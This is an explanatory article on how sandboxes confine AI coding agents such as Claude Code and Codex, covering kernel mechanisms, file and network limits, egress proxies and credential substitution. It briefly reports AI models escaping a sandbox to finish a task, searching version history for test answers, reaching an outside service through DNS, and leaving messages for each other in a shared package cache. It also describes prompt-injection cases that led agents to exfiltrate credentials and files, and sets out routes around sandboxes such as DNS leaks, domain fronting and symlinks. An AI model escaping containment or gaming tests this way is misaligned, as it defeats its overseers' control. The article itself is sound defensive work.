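# What Sandboxes for AI Coding Agents Confine, and When Confinement Begins

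## What is a sandbox for a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Both can work directly on a developer's computer, where the agent's commands have the same permissions as the developer's unless someone takes precautions. A sandbox is a boundary that limits which files a process can read or change, which network addresses it can contact and, in some designs, how much memory and processor time it can use. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces these limits.

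Security engineers have long run untrusted programs in sandboxes, but the practice is new for coding agents. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for macOS, cites about twenty agent sandboxes developed in a single year, but estimates, partly on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents don't use one.

### From a request to a running process

Suppose a developer opens a project and types "fix this failing test". The text goes first to the harness, the ordinary program that sends text to the model, carries out the model's tool calls and prompts the user for approval. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop that follows in a family of general-purpose assistants, and coding agents share its basic shape. The harness assembles a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools,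 context and the user's request. It sends this list to the model, which usually runs on the vendor's servers, and the model returns text. If that text includes a tool call, such as one to run the project's tests, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list back. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

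The model therefore accesses the developer's disk only through the harness. To run the tests, the harness starts a shell (the program that interprets typed commands), and the shell starts a test runner. The test runner loads the project's code and the libraries it depends on, and it may start other programs, such as a compiler or a local database. One short tool call can start a tree of processes, most of which neither the user nor the model named.

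Each process in the tree normally inherits all of the user's authority. Operating systems attach permissions to user accounts, and a new process runs under the account of the process that started it. Ordinary account permissions don't distinguish between commands written by a person and commands written by a model. The test runner can read the keys that give the developer access to other machines, alter the files that run whenever a new shell opens, and connect to any host on the internet. It also receives a copy of the environment variables, where developers often keep passwords for online services. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the chipmaker's in-house team of attackers, calls this inheritance a large and often overlooked exposure.

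### Where the harm comes from

The simplest source of harm is a model that makes a mistake without any attacker involved. It might delete the wrong directory or overwrite work that the developer had not saved elsewhere. Better models make fewer errors of this kind, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a less obvious kind, in which the model pursues the goal it was given in a way that nobody thought to block. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

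Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool output that steers the model away from the user's instructions. It works because the user's request and everything the agent has read are in the same list of messages. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing of trusted and untrusted text in all four of the assistants they tested. According to NVIDIA, a coding agent can encounter injected text in repositories, pull requests, version histories, the instruction files it loads from a project, and responses from MCP servers, separate programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Training makes these attacks succeed less often but does not eliminate them. On one benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

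Hostile text can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to launch Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that flags departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped it.

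An attacker who puts hostile code in a dependency doesn't need to influence the model. The agent installs the package, as the developer would have done, and the package's installation script runs with the developer's authority. Models add a further risk, listed in *SideKernel*, because they can invent a plausible package name under which an attacker has published malware.

Preventing these causes requires different measures (better training, better filtering, better vetting of packages), but a sandbox works the same way against all of them. Code inside the sandbox cannot leak a credential that was never put there, whatever caused the code to run. Anthropic also counts deliberate or careless misuse by the user as a category of risk. A sandbox offers much less protection against such misuse if the user can switch it off.

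Any such defence depends on assumptions about what can still be trusted. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) assume that, on a developer's machine, the sandboxed process may execute code under an attacker's influence. They trust the operating system's kernel, the sandbox's own supervising program and the harness. They exclude kernel flaws, side channels (leaks through indirect signs such as timing) and attempts to exhaust the whole machine's resources. Trust in the harness deserves the most scrutiny, because a harness reads project files and starts its own helper programs.

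### Why checking the command's text is not enough

Inspecting each command before it runs, with a list of patterns or a second model as reviewer, can miss effects that depend on files and network responses outside the command's text. For example, the command that runs a test suite is the same before and after someone adds a line to a test file that uploads the developer's keys. The harness can examine a tool call and its arguments, but NVIDIA points out that it cannot monitor or control what happens once a subprocess takes over. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a restricted one.

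Checking later helps only somewhat. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can examine the arguments of every new program just before the kernel starts it, including programs that other programs launch. But they describe the result as a signal and "not a containment boundary", since hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or contain its own version of it.

The harm from a missed match depends on what the list is for. Claude Code lets users list commands that should run outside its sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, which covers changes up to version 2.1.285, an entry for the container tool Docker does not match a script that calls Docker internally. This miss is harmless because the script stays inside the sandbox. The same weakness in a list of forbidden commands would be dangerous because it would let the script run.

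Checking the text of commands is still modestly useful inside a sandbox. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), a paper on training agents for command-line work, describes a filter that rejects recursive deletions and "fork bombs" (programs that copy themselves without end), even though every command runs in a sandbox. A recursive deletion could still destroy files that the agent has permission to change.

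### The sandbox and the approval policy

A sandbox determines what a process can do. It is distinct from an approval policy, which determines when the harness must stop and issue an approval prompt, a request for the user or a reviewing model to allow an action before it happens. Products often present the two together, and they are easy to confuse.

OpenAI's *Sandbox*, an undated page of the Codex documentation, treats the sandbox and approvals as separate settings. The sandbox setting ranges from read-only access, through write access to the workspace (the project directory where the agent is meant to work), to no restrictions. The approval setting ranges from asking the user before running any command outside a trusted set to never asking. If an agent has workspace access and never asks, it works without interruption, and any action beyond the boundary fails. An agent with full access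 that asks often gives the user many chances to refuse, but nothing limits a command once the user approves it.

The two controls also act at different times. According to Anthropic's documentation for the version given above, Claude Code's harness decides whether to allow a command before it runs, based on the command's text and, in one mode, a classifier's judgement. The operating system applies the sandbox to the running process, so the limit holds even when a command does more than its name suggests.

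When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may retry it outside, subject to the approval rules in force. If the retry is approved, the command runs without the sandbox's restrictions. Users and administrators can disable such retries. Where they are enabled, the sandbox is only as strong as the judgement behind each approval, and users approve the great majority of the prompts they see.

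### The operating-system building blocks

A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for something the program cannot do alone, such as opening a file, starting another program or sending data over a network. Ordinary programs have no other route to these resources, so limits in the kernel can hold even for code that isn't written to obey them.

A child process is one that another process, its parent, has started. On Linux, the parent usually creates a copy of itself (a "fork"), and the copy then replaces its own program with a new one (an "exec"). The copy keeps the parent's account, environment and restrictions, and a launcher can add further restrictions between the fork and the exec.

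The Linux man page *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as something that gives a group of processes what looks like their own instance of a resource shared by the whole system. A process in a new network namespace has no connection to the outside world until someone sets one up. A mount namespace gives processes their own arrangement of directories.

Linux control groups arrange processes in a tree and distribute resources such as memory and processor time along it (Heo, 2015, *Control Group v2*). A new process starts in its parent's group. Control groups cap resource use but don't restrict which of the user's files a process may read.

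Seccomp lets a process install a filter that the kernel applies to every system call made by that process and its children. The filter receives each call's number and arguments but cannot follow an argument that points elsewhere in memory, so it cannot read the name of a file that a program is trying to open. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* cautions that such filtering "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for people who build sandboxes.

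Landlock, another part of the Linux kernel, does handle files. Any process, even one without administrator rights, can use it to give up access to parts of the file system and to network ports (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). Child processes started afterwards inherit these restrictions, and processes can add more but cannot remove any.

Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that sets up namespaces without administrator rights and runs a command inside them. Claude Code and Codex both use it on Linux, according to the documentation already cited. On macOS, both use Seatbelt, a built-in framework through which the kernel limits a process and any processes it starts to the operations a profile permits.

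A container combines several of these mechanisms. It runs a program on the host's kernel, in its own namespaces and control groups and usually with its own set of system files. A virtual machine runs a complete guest system with a separate kernel. Hostile code in a container can exploit a flaw in the shared kernel to take over the entire computer. NVIDIA therefore groups Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary containers together as shared-kernel sandboxes, and recommends virtual machines where possible.

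In the training sandbox from *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, a launcher first creates a child process in new user and network namespaces, which removes outbound connections. The child gives up the ability to gain further privileges, installs Landlock rules that confine its writes to one working directory, and only then starts the shell that runs the agent's command. The parent process ends the whole session if the command runs too long.

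### Scope and timing

Even a well-built sandbox confines only the processes running inside it, and only once it takes effect.

A sandbox can leave part of a coding agent unconfined. Suppose a developer sets Claude Code's sandbox to block reads from a directory of keys. A shell command that tries to open a key will fail. But the harness's built-in file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox, so the developer needs a separate permission rule to stop it from reading the keys, according to Anthropic's documentation for the same version. To cover the file tools, MCP servers and other helpers with one boundary, Anthropic advises running the entire Claude Code process inside its sandbox runtime or a container.

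A sandbox can fail to block access that a process gained before its restrictions began. Suppose a program opens a file of credentials and then applies Landlock rules that forbid access to that file. Salaün notes that the restrictions do not cover files that were already open. The program can keep reading the credentials, and so can any child process that receives the open file from it. Applying the rules first, or closing the file before any untrusted code starts, prevents this.

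Enrolment is the event by which a running or newly created process becomes subject to a sandbox's rules. The unconfined interval is the time before enrolment, when agent-related code can already act. Faults in scope and timing can occur independently. A whole-process sandbox, which confines the harness and everything it starts, has wide scope, but if it takes effect late it cannot retrieve data that has already left the machine. A per-command sandbox, which confines each command, can be in force before the command's first instruction and still leave the harness free to read any file the user can.

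## Which resources does a sandbox restrict?

A sandbox applies separate rules to each kind of resource that a process inside it might use. The table lists the resources that matter most for a coding agent.

| Resource | Harm it enables | Usual restriction | What the restriction misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| File writes | Lost work; code planted where a trusted program will run it | Read-only mounts; Landlock or Seatbelt path rules | Workspace files that someone later runs outside the sandbox |
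| File reads | Theft of keys, source code and personal files | Path rules; a mount namespace without the files | Secrets kept among ordinary project files |
| Network egress | Theft of data; remote control of the machine | A network namespace and a filtering proxy | The content sent to a permitted host |
| Credentials and environment variables | Use of the user's accounts, even after the session ends | Clearing variables; placeholders that a proxy replaces | Misuse of a credential through the proxy |
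| Local sockets and similar channels | Requests to more powerful programs outside the sandbox | Hidden socket files; seccomp; Landlock | Anything a reachable service will do on request |
| Process creation and debugging | Interference with other programs, including the harness | Process namespaces; seccomp | Harmful code in a permitted process |
| Devices | Access to hardware; attacks on drivers | A minimal set of device files; a virtual machine | Flaws in the drivers that remain exposed |
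| Processor time and memory | A stalled or crashed machine | Control groups; time limits | Harm that needs few resources |

### File writes

A process that can write anywhere can destroy work or plant code for a more trusted program to run later. NVIDIA gives several examples. The file `~/.zshrc` runs whenever a new shell opens, a changed address in `~/.gitconfig` can send data to an attacker's server, and a tampered copy of Python in the user's own program directory can give an attacker lasting access. The sandbox doesn't restrict the planted code when it runs, because the program running it is outside the sandbox.

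Sandboxes usually leave only the workspace and a temporary directory writable. On Linux, a launcher can mount everything else read-only in a new mount namespace or apply Landlock rules. On macOS, it can use a Seatbelt profile. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in locked-down environments, mounts the home and system directories read-only. An agent that tries to write there gets only the ordinary error for a read-only file system.

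Some files inside the workspace are also dangerous to let an agent change, including the agent's own settings, editor configuration, and Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically at set points, such as before a commit). According to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing these files, and users cannot exempt a path without turning off file isolation altogether. If a protected file does not exist yet, the Linux version puts an empty read-only file in its place while the command runs. This protection sometimes interferes with normal work. For example, `git merge` fails if it has to replace a protected file.

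A list of protected files cannot cover every risky write, because an agent has to edit code that people and tools will later run. For this reason, the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Permissions* advises Codex users to treat writes to scripts, build steps and package-manager hooks as sensitive. A rule based on file paths cannot distinguish a useful change to a build script from a harmful one.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) does part of its checking when work leaves the sandbox. The agent works on a copy of the project in a virtual machine, and its changes come back as a patch. A program on the host applies the patch file by file and requires explicit consent for files that control automation, such as the workflows that run after each upload to a shared repository. The consent rule depends on file names, so a harmful line in an ordinary test file would not trigger it.

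Path checks can also fail on symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Anthropic warns that a link inside a permitted folder can give access to files outside it unless the software follows the link before checking the path.

### File reads

Designers often restrict reads less than writes because a program reads from many more places than it changes. A test runner may write only a report and some temporary files, but it has to load an interpreter, shared libraries, certificates and configuration from across the disk. NVIDIA notes that sandboxes often need files such as `~/.zshrc` to reproduce the developer's environment. In its guidance, NVIDIA lists limits on writes outside the workspace as mandatory and limits on reads only as recommended.

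By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, according to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026. Blocking network access reduces the risk of leaking those credentials but does not remove it, because a command's output still goes to the model. If a command prints a key, the key leaves the machine by a route that the sandbox's network rules don't cover.

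A user can restrict reads by denying known sensitive locations or by denying everything and permitting only what the work requires. Denying known locations leaves a secret exposed if nobody listed it. Denying everything by default protects those secrets too, but it breaks tools that need a file the user didn't permit. OpenAI's documentation of July 2026 includes a sample profile for Codex that denies access to the whole disk, then permits the workspace and a minimal set of paths for common developer tools.

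Secrets inside the project are harder to handle. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions, distinguishes secrets that a program can recognise by location from those it can recognise only by name. Keys for remote login are in a fixed directory, and hiding that directory rarely stops a build. A project's `.env` file often contains passwords, but the application may need to read it to run. The catalogue leaves open whether to keep the file readable, which lets injected text steer the agent to it, or to block access and stop some ordinary work.

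Codex can deny access to such files by pattern. On Linux, it expands the pattern into a list of matching files before the sandbox starts, sometimes searching only to a directory depth the user sets. The rule's coverage therefore depends on what that search finds.

### Why file and network limits need each other

A command that can read the user's keys can send them to anyone if the sandbox doesn't limit network access. If the sandbox limits the command to a few hosts but doesn't limit file access, the command can change a program that runs outside the sandbox, or that program's settings file, and the program can use the whole network.

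Anthropic warns users about the second problem if they turn off Claude Code's file isolation. Without this isolation, a sandboxed command could write to shell startup files, programs that the user runs by name, or Claude Code's own settings, and so gain more access on the next run. An administrator can lock the list of permitted hosts, but the lock applies only to commands inside the sandbox.

An exception to a sandbox's file limits can weaken its network limits, and vice versa. For example, permission to write to a directory of programs can also give an agent network access.

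### Egress control step by step

NVIDIA lists data theft and remote control by an attacker, who can then explore the machine, as the main dangers of open network access. A sandbox with no network access prevents both, but it also prevents the agent from installing a package. Kernel rules alone offer few options between full access and none. Landlock can limit a process to certain ports, but nearly all websites use the same port, so a port rule can't allow one site and block another. Wang and Zheng therefore keep fixed limits, such as paths and ports, in the kernel and leave decisions that depend on the request to a supervising program.

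For network traffic, the supervising program is usually a proxy, which receives connections from the sandbox and makes its own to the outside. On Linux, the launcher starts the command in a new network namespace with no route out. On macOS, which has no network namespaces, Claude Code's Seatbelt profile blocks every connection except the one to the proxy, according to the October 2026 documentation.

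The empty namespace also cuts the command off from the proxy, so the launcher has to provide another route to it. *Aegis OS* (2026), a runtime for several coding agents on one machine, uses a Unix socket, a local channel that programs can open much like a file. A small program inside the namespace listens at the address where tools expect a proxy. It forwards their traffic through the socket to a relay on the host, which passes it to the real proxy. Because other agents' sockets are visible from inside a sandbox, every connection must include a random token that identifies the sandbox it came from.

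Firewall rules can also force the agent's traffic through the proxy, without an empty namespace. *Permission Denied* ties such rules to the user account that runs the agent, as does *Steerability via constraints* (2026), a paper on oversight of coding agents. The firewall rejects any traffic from that account that would bypass the proxy.

Environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` tell programs where to find the proxy. The package manager npm and the download tool curl use these variables. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore them, so they cannot connect even to a permitted host, as Anthropic documents for Claude Code. A hostile program cannot bypass the proxy by ignoring the variables, because the proxy is its only route to the network.

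To open an encrypted connection, a program sends the proxy a CONNECT request with a hostname and port. The proxy checks the hostname against its list and allows the connection, refuses it, or holds it for a decision. In Ghosh's system, a connection to an unlisted host waits up to two minutes for a person on the host machine to approve it.

The proxy then looks up the host's network address through the Domain Name System (DNS). A lookup can carry data out of the sandbox, because the server responsible for a domain receives the names that clients look up. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the network filter did not cover. If the proxy performs all lookups, the sandbox needs no DNS access. Ghosh's proxy looks up an unlisted name only after someone approves the connection.

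Finally, the proxy should check the address that a permitted name resolves to, which could be a service on the user's own machine or the internal address from which cloud servers obtain credentials. The proxy also has to connect to the exact address it checked, since a second lookup might return a different one (an attack known as DNS rebinding). Ghosh's proxy blocks all private addresses, and Codex does so by default, according to the July 2026 documentation. Claude Code blocks names that resolve only to the local machine and similar addresses, but permits an approved name on a company's internal network. Before version 2.1.284, it made no such check.

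Mistakes in the filter can defeat this arrangement. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the open-source package that Claude Code's sandbox depends on. When a policy listed no permitted domains, the package did not properly enforce the network restriction, so sandboxed code could send network requests outside the sandbox. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

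### What a hostname list cannot see

Most web traffic uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the data sent between the program and the server. A proxy that only relays this traffic can read the hostname in the CONNECT request and usually a server name in the program's first TLS message. It cannot read the page address, headers or content, so it cannot distinguish a download from an upload or one customer's account from another's.

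The hostname a proxy sees may not be the site a program reaches. Many websites share servers, and some server operators route a request by a name inside its encrypted part. A program can show the proxy a permitted name and put a different site's name in the encrypted part, a technique called domain fronting. Ghosh's proxy requires the server name in the TLS message to match the CONNECT request, and refuses connections that encrypt the server name. This catches a mismatch between the two visible names, but the proxy would have to decrypt the request to check the third name inside it.

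A proxy can decrypt traffic if the sandbox trusts a certificate authority that the proxy controls. The proxy presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request, then opens a separate encrypted connection to the server. This lets it permit downloads and refuse uploads. But it also handles every password and document in readable form, and programs that don't accept the new certificate authority stop working. *Steerability via constraints* leaves traffic encrypted to keep the content from the proxy, which makes the rules coarser. By default, Ghosh decrypts only connections to hosts that need a credential from the proxy.

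Data can also leave through a service that the user meant to permit. Anthropic describes such a case in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. The sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to function. A malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's account. The proxy let the traffic through because the destination was on the allowed list.

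Anthropic concluded that an entry on the list of allowed hosts is better understood as a "capability grant", because it permits every function the host offers. It therefore added a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and accepts only requests carrying that session's own token. This works well for a service the sandbox's developer controls. For other services, the user needs a proxy that can parse the service's requests, or an account with very limited rights.

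Package services are a less obvious way for data to leave a sandbox. Ghosh notes that the Go package proxy fetches material on a caller's behalf, so it can pass workspace data to other hosts. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on an incident in which agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache. Someone has to consider what each allowed domain can be used for, so longer lists are harder to review. *Permission Denied* uses a fixed list of 205 domains chosen for evaluation tasks, and one developer would find it difficult to review a list that long.

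### Credentials and environment variables

A stolen credential lets an attacker act as the user from another machine, even after the sandbox has closed. *CapSeal* (2026), which proposes a broker for agents' credentials, argues that an agent should not hold a bearer credential, which works for whoever has it, because text can steer the agent and the agent has outside connections. A model that has seen the credential can also transform it before sending it out, so a filter that searches for the exact text may miss it.

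The simplest protection is to withhold credentials. A launcher can hide credential files and clear environment variables before it starts a command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes removing every variable with a secret-sounding name and requiring explicit approval when a tool needs a token. Filtering by name misses passwords in variables with ordinary names, such as a password inside a database address. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block, so it protects only the files and variables someone has listed.

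Withholding a credential from an agent also blocks authorised work that needs it. Credential substitution lets the agent use a credential without receiving it. The user gives the real credential to the proxy and names the hosts that may receive it. The launcher puts a random placeholder where the tool expects its key, and the tool builds its request with the placeholder. The proxy decrypts the request, checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real credential and forwards the request. Willison reports that Deno Sandbox, a hosted service, and a project by the cloud company Fly use this design.

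Ghosh's proxy inserts the credential only for an exact hostname and only in one request header. In traffic it can read, it blocks the placeholder anywhere else. It also removes the real credential from responses, in case a server repeats it.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a closely related method, in which a separate vault adds the credential. The sandboxed code supplied no credential, but its request to GitHub was authenticated and succeeded. Searches of the sandbox's 20 environment variables and 12 common credential locations found no secrets. The test shows that authenticated work is possible without exposing the credential, but it covers only one implementation and a fixed set of 16 probes.

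Some credentials are difficult to substitute. Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature that the client calculates from the request and a secret key, so the proxy has to recalculate it. Claude Code's proxy does this for ordinary requests but not for some streaming uploads and pre-signed addresses, according to the October 2026 documentation. Claude Code can also replace only the secret part of a credential file, which it finds with a pattern. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the real file readable by default. Anthropic advises blocking the entire file when a pattern might miss the secret.

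A local helper can supply credentials without decrypting the agent's traffic. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, the agent sends a request to a helper on the same machine. The helper adds the credentials and forwards the request to the outside service. It also limits the rate, destination and size of requests, because an attacker who controls the agent can still use the helper.

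Every form of substitution has the same weakness. *Aegis OS* gives the example of a GitHub token that can be sent only to GitHub's host. An agent under an attacker's influence could still use it to publish private code on a public GitHub page, even though the token itself stays secret. A token with narrower permissions would prevent this, as would proxy rules that limit which operations the token can authorise.

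### Local sockets, other processes and debugging

A program inside the sandbox may be able to send requests to a more powerful program outside, which then acts for it. Docker's control socket is a common example. Anthropic warns that access to it effectively grants access to the host, because the service behind the socket has far more privileges than the sandboxed command. On macOS, Apple Events let one application send commands to another. Claude Code's sandbox blocks them by default, and Anthropic says allowing them removes the isolation of code execution.

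A network namespace covers only some of these channels. Most Unix sockets appear as files, and programs in the sandbox can still reach them if those files are visible there. Linux also has abstract sockets, which have a name but no file and belong to a network namespace. *Security Policy*, a document for a sandbox used on shared research computers, lists abstract sockets as a known gap because that sandbox shares the host's network. It also notes that Landlock could not block connections to Unix sockets.

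Newer versions of Landlock close part of this gap. According to the Linux kernel documentation, version 4 added limits on TCP, which carries most web traffic. Version 6 added limits on abstract sockets and on signals, which one process uses to stop or interrupt another. Version 9 added limits on connections to socket files, and version 10 added limits on UDP, a simpler protocol than TCP. Salaün recommends that programs apply whichever limits the running kernel supports. The same sandbox can therefore leave more channels open on an older kernel, and a user may not notice unless the tool reports which limits it applied.

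Sandboxes for coding agents normally let commands start other programs, since a build may start hundreds of them. These programs inherit the sandbox's restrictions. Access to processes outside the sandbox is more dangerous. A debugger can read another process's memory and change what that process does, so a command that attached a debugger to the harness could take the harness's credentials or make it act outside the sandbox.

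A separate process namespace hides outside processes from the sandboxed command, and a seccomp filter can block the system calls that debuggers use. Running inside an ordinary container can prevent full separation, so Claude Code's sandbox may need a weaker mode that exposes information about the container's other processes. Anthropic advises using this mode only if the container already provides enough isolation. Even with these measures, a permitted process, such as the test runner, can still run harmful code with the access it already has.

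### Devices, processor time and memory

Linux represents most hardware as files, and programs use these files to send requests to drivers in the kernel. Access to a camera or disk exposes its data, and a flaw in a driver can give an attacker control of the kernel. Most builds need only a few simple devices, such as the source of random numbers, so a launcher can leave out the rest. From version 5, Landlock can also restrict the device-specific commands that a program sends. A virtual machine restricts access further by giving the guest its own small set of emulated devices. Ghosh's machines have no network card and communicate only through a few channels that the host controls. If the work requires a graphics processor, the user has to expose a large and complex driver again.

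Limits on processor time and memory address more ordinary failures. *AgentBay* (2025), a paper on sandboxes that people and agents share, mentions infinite loops, programs that never release their memory, and competition between agents for the same machine. Control groups cap the total processor time and memory a sandbox can use, and a watchdog outside the sandbox can end work that runs too long. The watchdog should end the whole session, as in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, so that no background job keeps running after the command that started it has ended.

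Suitable resource limits depend on the work. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that use small models, limits code to 30–60 seconds of processor time and 256 MB of memory by default, and to 100 processes when it uses Docker. These limits suit short scripts but would probably stop many software builds. A sample container command on the developer site DZone allows 4 GB of memory, two processors and 256 processes. Such limits don't protect secrets, because copying a key takes almost no time or memory.

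### A worked example: installing dependencies and running tests

Suppose an agent has to install a JavaScript project's dependencies and then run its tests. The project uses npm to install public packages and has a lock file, which records the exact version of each package. The two steps have different needs, so each can have its own policy.

| Resource | Installing dependencies | Running the tests |
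|---|---|---|
| File writes | A scratch directory and a temporary directory | A directory for test reports and a temporary directory |
| File reads | System libraries, Node.js, npm, and copies of the package manifest and lock file | System libraries, Node.js, the source code, the tests and the installed packages; no `.env` files |
| Network egress | `registry.npmjs.org`, port 443, through the proxy | None |
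| Credentials | None; for a private registry, a placeholder tied to that host | None; invented values where a test expects a key |
| Local sockets | The bridge to the proxy | Only those that the tests create |
| Processes | Child processes allowed; no access to processes outside | The same |
| Devices | Basic devices such as the random-number source | The same |
| Processor time and memory | Two processors, 4 GB, 256 processes, ten minutes | Two processors, 4 GB, 256 processes, five minutes |

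The memory, processor and process limits follow the DZone sample, and the time limits are starting points to adjust. After installation, the launcher provides the installed packages to the test step as a read-only directory.

During installation, a package's scripts may run code that nobody on the project has read. The sandbox leaves the network partly open for this step but keeps the scripts from reading the source code or the user's keys. During testing, the same packages can read the source code but have no network access. A single policy that allowed everything both steps need would let untrusted code read the source and send it out.

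The test policy is close to the general one in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, which requires writes(P) ⊆ W, reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R, net(P) = ∅ and wall(P) ≤ T for a process P and all its descendants. W is the workspace, R is a set of read-only paths and T is a limit on elapsed time. The test policy in the table is stricter about writes, because a test run rarely needs to change the code it is testing. The agent can still edit the source between runs, under whatever rules apply to its editing tools.

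Some projects will need exceptions. A package may download a prebuilt program from another host during installation, which will fail until the user permits that host. The permission should end when the command finishes. Claude Code has supported host lists for individual commands in one of its modes since version 2.1.271, according to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation. A Python project would need two hosts from the start, `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, which Ghosh groups together for this purpose. Tests that use a database can often start one inside the sandbox, because a Linux network namespace has a private local network.

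Some risk remains because the registry accepts uploads as well as downloads. A hostile script could upload anything it can read, but in this design it can read little more than the names and versions of the project's packages. A local mirror that only serves downloads would close this route too. The installed code remains untrusted, and if the developer later starts the project in an ordinary terminal, the same packages run with the developer's full authority.

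## Which parts of a coding agent run inside the sandbox?

A coding agent usually consists of several processes, and a sandbox may enclose only some of them. The harness contains the built-in tools that read and edit files. It also starts shell commands, MCP servers and hooks (commands that the user or the project has set to run at certain points, such as after each edit). It connects to the model and usually stores the credentials for that connection. The model runs on the vendor's servers, so a sandbox on the developer's side can't confine it. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that a sandbox also doesn't change what the harness sends to those servers.

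### Three placements

Besides the per-command and whole-process sandboxes, developers can use an external sandbox, a separate container or machine that runs the agent's code while the harness runs elsewhere. In the diagram, curly braces mark the sandbox and arrows mark requests that cross its boundary.

```
Per-command sandbox
  harness, file tools, MCP servers, hooks, credentials
      -> { one shell command and its child processes }

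Whole-process sandbox
  { harness, file tools, MCP servers, hooks, shell commands }
      -> proxy -> model provider and other permitted hosts

External sandbox
  harness, MCP servers, hooks, credentials
      -> { shell commands, workspace or a copy of it }
```

The table shows the usual arrangement, though products differ in the details.

| Part of the agent | Per-command sandbox | Whole-process sandbox | External sandbox |
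|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Inside, apart from exceptions | Inside | Inside |
| Built-in file tools | Outside, under the harness's own rules | Inside | Outside, unless the harness sends file operations to the sandbox |
| Local MCP servers | Outside | Inside | Usually outside |
| Hooks | Outside | Inside | Usually outside |
| Model connection | Outside | Starts inside, so the sandbox must permit the provider's host | Outside |
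| Stored credentials | Outside, but commands may be able to read the files that hold them | Inside, unless a proxy adds them to requests | Outside |

Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines each shell command separately. Its rules for those commands do not apply to the harness's file tools. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the sandbox's list of permitted domains also does not limit Claude Code's own web-fetching tool.

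Leaving the file tools outside the sandbox is easier to justify than leaving the helper programs outside. A file tool performs one known operation, and the harness can check the path first, whereas an MCP server is a separate program that can do whatever it was written to do. According to the same documentation, local MCP servers, hooks, language servers (programs that analyse source code) and the helper that fetches the user's API key all run with the user's full access.

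Even a path check can fail when the path goes through a symbolic link. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) cites a disclosure that six coding assistants wrote to a file in the user's home directory through a symbolic link in the project. Their approval prompts showed the name of the link instead of the file it pointed to. If a sandbox around the harness had made the home directory read-only, the kernel would have blocked the write, whatever the prompt showed.

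### Why the harness needs more access than the commands

A test run needs the source code, an interpreter and somewhere to write its report. The harness has to contact the model provider, keep the user signed in, save settings and history between sessions, and show approval prompts. It may also fetch web pages or start an MCP server that queries a database on the same machine. In a per-command design, the harness also has to start each sandbox and determine which commands run without one.

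Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime can enclose the whole of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, the user then has to permit writes to the project, a temporary directory and Claude Code's own configuration files. Claude Code also needs permission to connect to the model provider and, when the user signs in with an account, to two more hosts. A test suite needs none of those configuration files or hosts, but it has access to all of them because it runs inside the same boundary.

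In *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, Chase (2026) quotes the developer Nuno Campos, who says that if the whole agent runs in one sandbox, no part of it can have more privileges than the shell tool. If such an agent has a tool that can fetch any web page, any code the model writes therefore has the same unlimited web access. A harness outside the sandbox can provide the tool without giving commands inside the sandbox network access.

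Developers can also combine the two kinds of boundary by running Claude Code in a container or virtual machine with its per-command sandbox turned on. The container or virtual machine then limits the harness, and the sandbox limits the commands further. This takes more work to set up, and in some containers the sandbox runs only in its weaker mode.

### The case for keeping the harness outside

Chase notes that if the harness runs inside the sandbox, the model's API key normally has to be there too, where hostile code or injected instructions may be able to steal it. The agent's own code and prompts are also easier to steal in that setup. If only the commands run inside the sandbox, the key can stay outside with the harness.

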